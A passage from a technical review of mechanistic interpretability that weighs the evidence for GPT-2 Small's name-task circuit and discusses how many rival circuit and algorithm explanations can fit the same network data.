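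There is less evidence for the other classes. The researchers did not check the duplicate-token heads' weights to confirm that they copy position, and they say they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The eight backup name-movers are named for what they contribute after an ablation, and they don't all follow the same rule. Four behave much like name-movers, and two attend to both names equally and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the subject, and head 9.7 attends to the subject's second mention and writes against it.

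### What the middle heads signal

The strongest evidence in the paper is for a representational claim: at the final "to", the S-inhibition heads' outputs encode both which name is repeated and where it first occurred, and later heads use both. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues took these heads' outputs from altered sentences and put them into the original run. For example, swapping the two names in the opening clause reverses the position information but leaves the repeated name the same. The resulting logit differences were:

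| Information about the repeated name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing both signals makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Reversing only the position is enough to change the answer, but reversing only the name is not. The table fits a simple sum fairly well:

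logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original information and −1 for the reverse. The name variable can also be 0, for an unrelated name. The average error is about 7% of the normal logit difference.

The format of the position signal is less certain. Using outputs from sentences with a longer opening barely changed the result (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John" rather than their positions in the text.

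Franco and colleagues' results suggest that the content may also depend on the order of the names. The circuits they traced in GPT-2 Small fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the giver or the recipient was named first. Head 9.9 received markedly different signals in the two groups, with a negative cosine similarity. When the giver came first, a language model labelled the main signal "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient came first, its labels described vaguer structural cues.

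A single position variable with a different value for each order could also produce this difference, so the signals alone don't show that the network has two mechanisms. The connections also differed between the groups, which is better evidence of two mechanisms. The labels are less reliable, since only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small passed the paper's test for having a meaningful label. With only two names, "avoid the first" and "choose the second" always give the same answer, so separating them would require sentences with three names.

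### Whether the network follows the procedure

Wang and colleagues inferred the complete procedure from tests of its parts. Their faithfulness test used the network's own heads. They did not test whether the network would behave the same way if the three written steps replaced those heads.

They did test one of the procedure's predictions by adding a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before the giver's second mention, so that both names occur twice. The procedure, taken literally, would discard both names and leave no basis for choosing between them. A network that used grammar to identify the giver should be almost unaffected. GPT-2 Small's behaviour was between the two. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned the giver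 instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length does not explain the errors.

Repetition clearly matters, and "favour the name with less evidence of repetition" describes the network better than "discard any name that occurs twice", which is too strong. However, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover.

### The model's mistakes

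The written procedure never fails on the template sentences, so it cannot explain why GPT-2 Small occasionally does. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the 26-head circuit reproduces those failures. In 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the wrong name 884 times. With averages as replacements, the circuit matched the model's choice on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because errors are rare, agreement across all sentences was still nearly 99%. With values from single sentences, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but agreement on correct answers fell to about 91%.

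To find what was missing, the researchers searched for heads to add, then tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new sentences, on which the model had made 225 errors. The original circuit reproduced 32 of the errors. With 63 more pairings of a head and a position, it reproduced 169 but lost 106 correct answers. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors, compared with 75% for the chosen ones. Simply biasing the circuit towards the giver's name reproduced 20%.

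Many of the recovered errors depended on the object. For 137 of them, Zhang and colleagues changed what the added heads read at the object's position to what they would have read if the object were a snack. The circuit then produced the right name in 107 of these cases. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Information about the object therefore reaches the heads that are supposed to signal only the repeated name. The researchers could not say which property of the object matters.

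### Other sentence forms

The next test is whether a circuit found on one form of the task works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did not use the 26-head circuit. They ran an automated search on each form separately, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested each circuit on the other forms. The table gives faithfulness in GPT-2 Small, where 1 matches the full model:

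| Circuit found on | Tested on | Score | Score of the circuit found on the tested form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient named first | Giver named first | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Giver named first | Recipient named first | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| People's names | Letters ("Person X") | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Letters ("Person X") | People's names | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The gap in the second row is small enough to be sampling noise, so the circuit carries over in only one direction. Six of the seven pairs of forms followed this pattern. The circuits for names and letters failed to carry over in either direction, and they shared far fewer connections than circuits found on two halves of the same data. But the letter prompts end in "Person", a word that has already occurred three times in the sentence, so they change more than the vocabulary. A slower method that ablates each connection directly gave similar results for the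 four transfers in the table.

These results make it risky to treat one faithfulness score as evidence of one mechanism, because Wang and colleagues mixed both name orders in their data. The results don't show that the 26-head circuit fails on other forms. Rai and colleagues demonstrated the risk with two tasks, choosing a recipient and continuing a repeated sequence. The circuit for the second task scored −0.47 on the first, but a single circuit found on a mixture of the two scored 0.63 on both. Miller and colleagues had already found that the 26-head circuit is more faithful when the giver comes first.

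### A verdict on the algorithmic claim

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* passes the algorithmic claim because ablations and weight analysis "jointly support" it, but leaves the algorithmic column of its evidence table empty. The claim would not pass under Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity*, which requires interchange interventions based on a stated causal model. The *Case Study* also misreports the central number in two places. It gives 87% as the drop from ablating the circuit, when 87% is what remained after everything outside the circuit was ablated.

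The pass overstates the evidence, because it counts support for separate steps as support for the whole procedure. But the empty column omits an experiment that is very close to an interchange intervention. Exchanging the S-inhibition heads' outputs changes which name the later heads treat as repeated, and the preferred name changes as the procedure predicts. The experiment uses those outputs directly, without a fitted map that could do the computation itself. However, Wang and colleagues reported only average logit differences, and they tested one variable on one family of sentences.

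The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that, on the template sentences, GPT-2 Small's middle heads signal the identity and position of the repeated name, and the name-movers use that signal to choose which name to copy. This claim is both representational and functional, and it covers part of an algorithm. The sentences with two repeated names count against a literal reading of the hypothesis that the network discards repeated names and outputs the one that remains, but it is still a useful hypothesis about the whole procedure.

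A larger version of the same exchange could settle whether the algorithmic claim is justified. Researchers would first write a causal model with one variable for how strongly each name counts as repeated and another for the influence of the object. They would then exchange the S-inhibition heads' outputs between individual sentences and count how often GPT-2 Small's answer matched the causal model's prediction, using random heads from the same layers as a baseline. The sentences should include three names, two repeated names and cases that GPT-2 Small gets wrong. If the predictions held across all of these, the algorithmic claim would be justified. If they held only on the original templates, only the narrower claim would be. If each name order needed its own causal model, there would be two procedures to explain.

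## When several explanations fit the same evidence

Two quite different causal models of the name task might both pass every test proposed for GPT-2 Small, and the tests would then give no reason to prefer either. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would single out one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow the term in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to ask whether the field's own standards single out one explanation of a behaviour.

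### Every explanation of a tiny network

The main example is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. At least two circuits can compute it. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only A is 1 or only B is 1.

| A | B | At least one | Not both | First circuit (both hold) | Only A | Only B | Second circuit (either holds) |
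|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuits' outputs agree in every row, so only the intermediate values can show which circuit a network uses. For example, the first circuit's intermediate values are the same in both middle rows, while the second circuit's differ between them.

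Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched for explanations in two ways. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own, kept those that made no errors, and looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate that matched its activations. Starting from algorithms, they took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, accepting a match only if every interchange intervention had the predicted result.

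| Question | What passed |
|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | 85 circuits |
| What do the circuit's neurons compute? | 536 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the formulas tested |
| Where is the algorithm? | 159 locations for the two formulas |

One reason for the large numbers is that activations are continuous, so a researcher has to choose a threshold to read them as the 0s and 1s of a logic gate. In another XOR network, which the paper describes in detail, one neuron counts as "not both" if the threshold is −0.003 and as "neither" if it is 0.321. Two neurons in that network also track "at least one" equally well, so the same formula fits either neuron.

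The counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Four of the 56 formulas tested on that second network passed, but they form two pairs. The formulas in each pair differ only in whether they use a value or its opposite, such as "both" instead of "not both", and one pair is the other with a redundant step added. The choice between neurons and the choice of cut-off are real differences, however.

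Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

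### Rival circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list every candidate in a language model, but researchers can look for a second circuit after finding a first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did this for the name task in GPT-2 by penalising any reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit still ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. Twenty such circuits had 11 connections in common.

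A circuit that works alone may not work the way the intact model does. Chen and colleagues found one with only three connections, running from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output, which chose the right name 86.7% of the time. In this circuit, head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, receives nothing that could direct its attention, so it probably attends to every token equally and lowers the score of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. In the intact model, it attends to "Mary" and lowers the score of that name, which is the right answer.

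*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) combined published choices of search method, ablation, scoring metric and other settings on the name task, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale then summarized each circuit only by its size and whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers. These summaries differed in 73.2% of pairs, with 48% of circuits mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the layer descriptions alone differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

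Mahale's circuits agreed in their behaviour barely more often than chance, which seems to conflict with the finding by Bayat Makou and colleagues that circuits with different connections appeared to share a mechanism. The results could both be right, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words and kept the search method fixed, whereas Mahale varied the method, including the type of ablation, which can change the task a circuit has to perform.

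### Groups of neurons

Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, which then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studies whether such a group in smaller models is the only one that works, and whether it works on other questions. Each group has 12 neurons, so Yavuz could test all 4,096 of its subsets.

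The first experiment used ten questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons were about equally active on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relies on rather than information about a particular capital. Zeroing the same neurons also reduced the preference by 24% on ten new questions, and such transfer can be a sign that a group of neurons does something generic.

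The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied 12 neurons' activations from the first step ("Who is the main character?") into the full question. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba" in this example) in 28 of 32 cases across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

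In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has two mechanisms. The neurons' effects are nearly additive, so suppose each of the 12 shifts the preference by 1 logit. If the model prefers the right answer by 5.5 logits, any six neurons can change the answer, so two separate sets of six will each work. If it prefers the right answer by 6.5 logits, seven are needed, and any two sets of seven must overlap. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the preference was below 4 logits and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher, although Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the data.

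These groups had similar effects on rephrased questions, but only about 5% to 12% as much effect on other two-step questions. They are therefore tied to their own question, but they don't encode only "Simba". Copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect comes from disrupting that answer. These results come from 12 preselected neurons at the last token, and groups chosen another way might behave differently.

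### Reporting how many explanations pass

One response is to accept several explanations and report how many there are. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. If a researcher only wants to predict or control a network, an explanation that makes this possible may be enough. The comparison with mechanics is less reassuring for language models, because explanations that make the same predictions for every tested sentence may still make different predictions for the next one.

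Mahale proposes a rule for technical documents that companies file under the European Union's AI Act. A claim about a circuit would be stable enough to file only if a large share of reasonable analyses produced the same statement, at least 80% in the loosest version of the rule. For the name task, the most common statement came from 41% of analyses. The rule measures agreement, though, and analyses that share a flaw can agree on a false claim.

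### Adding constraints

Another response is to require more of an explanation, such as simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a rival explanation. The three-connection circuit raises another concern, because the smallest circuit may succeed by a shortcut that the intact model does not use.

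Circuits seem to overlap more when they have to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues ran one search method with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections when circuits only had to favour the right name, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Researchers can also restrict the maps between network and algorithm, because almost any algorithm fits if the maps are unrestricted. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component.

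### What stays the same when components change

A third response is to look for a procedure that stays the same while the components carrying it out change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 was copying names after 4 billion tokens. It abruptly stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over the copying.

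To see whether the procedure for the name task changed as well, the researchers tested three links: from the heads that detect repetition to the S-inhibition heads, from the S-inhibition heads to the name-movers, and from the name-movers and copy-suppression heads to the output. They scored each link by dividing the effect of ablating it by the effect of ablating everything that could act at the same point. The scores stayed fairly steady during training and were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which is good evidence that the links persist. But the researchers identified the links in the fully trained 160-million-parameter model and did not look for a different procedure at earlier stages. They also studied only simple tasks in one family of models, and warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

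Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, also found the name circuit in GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for a task about colours. In the colour task, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads ranked among the most important for at least one task, 25 were among the most important for both. On both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy the answer. The main difference is that the repetition steers the copying heads away from a name in one task and towards a colour in the other.

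GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do on names, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the copying heads changed as the name circuit predicts. This is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the overlap alone. The two tasks still count as using the same procedure only if it is described broadly enough, as in "use a repeated word to choose what to copy", because "discard the repeated name" fits only the name task.

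### Comparing interpretations without stating them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026), Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva compare two models without describing either one's procedure. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this approximately, they make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. If two models share an interpretation, each should be no closer to its own variants than to the other model.

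Each round makes two comparisons, one starting from each model. If s counts how often a model's own variant is closer over n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The score is 0 if the model's own variant is closer in all 20, 0.6 if it is closer in 14, and 1 if it is closer in 10, the number expected by chance.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Scores were high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting procedures, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score therefore also reflects how different two procedures are.

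On the name task, the average score was 0.73 within one of the two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. This fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that copy-suppression heads help Pythia models choose the right name but hinder GPT-2 Small. However, models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the procedure.

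Sun and Toneva hold that an interpretation is always relative to a chosen level of abstraction, meaning how finely it divides the computation into variables. Otherwise, any two models with the same outputs would share an interpretation. A model that sorts and a model that counts would be equivalent, for example, because "take the list and give the right answer" describes both in one step. The drawback is that one network can have a different interpretation at each level. Explanations can also conflict at a fixed level, as Méloux and colleagues' did even though all of them used logic gates.

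### Which claims suffer most

Non-uniqueness is the biggest problem for algorithmic claims. Several topographic claims can be true together, because different sets of components can each be sufficient for a behaviour. The same is true of connectomic claims about sufficient sets of connections. A network can also encode one variable in several places. In these cases, the error is often just writing "the circuit" instead of "a circuit".

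The component and the text determine whether a statistical claim is true. The choice of component can still vary, because sparse autoencoders can learn different features in each training run, and Hu and colleagues consider such features underdetermined as mechanisms. Several functional claims about a particular head may fit the same evidence, but researchers can often distinguish between them by testing more inputs.

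An algorithmic explanation describes the steps a network takes during a run, so two procedures with conflicting intermediate steps cannot both be right unless the network runs both. Each explanation also combines choices about components, connections, encodings and operations, which multiplies the number of possible explanations. In the XOR network, 85 circuits led to about 45,500 interpretations. Explanations that agree on every tested input may still disagree on untested ones, and predicting what the network does on those is usually the reason for wanting an algorithm. Those disagreements are also the best way to choose between explanations, as they were for the Clock and the Pizza.
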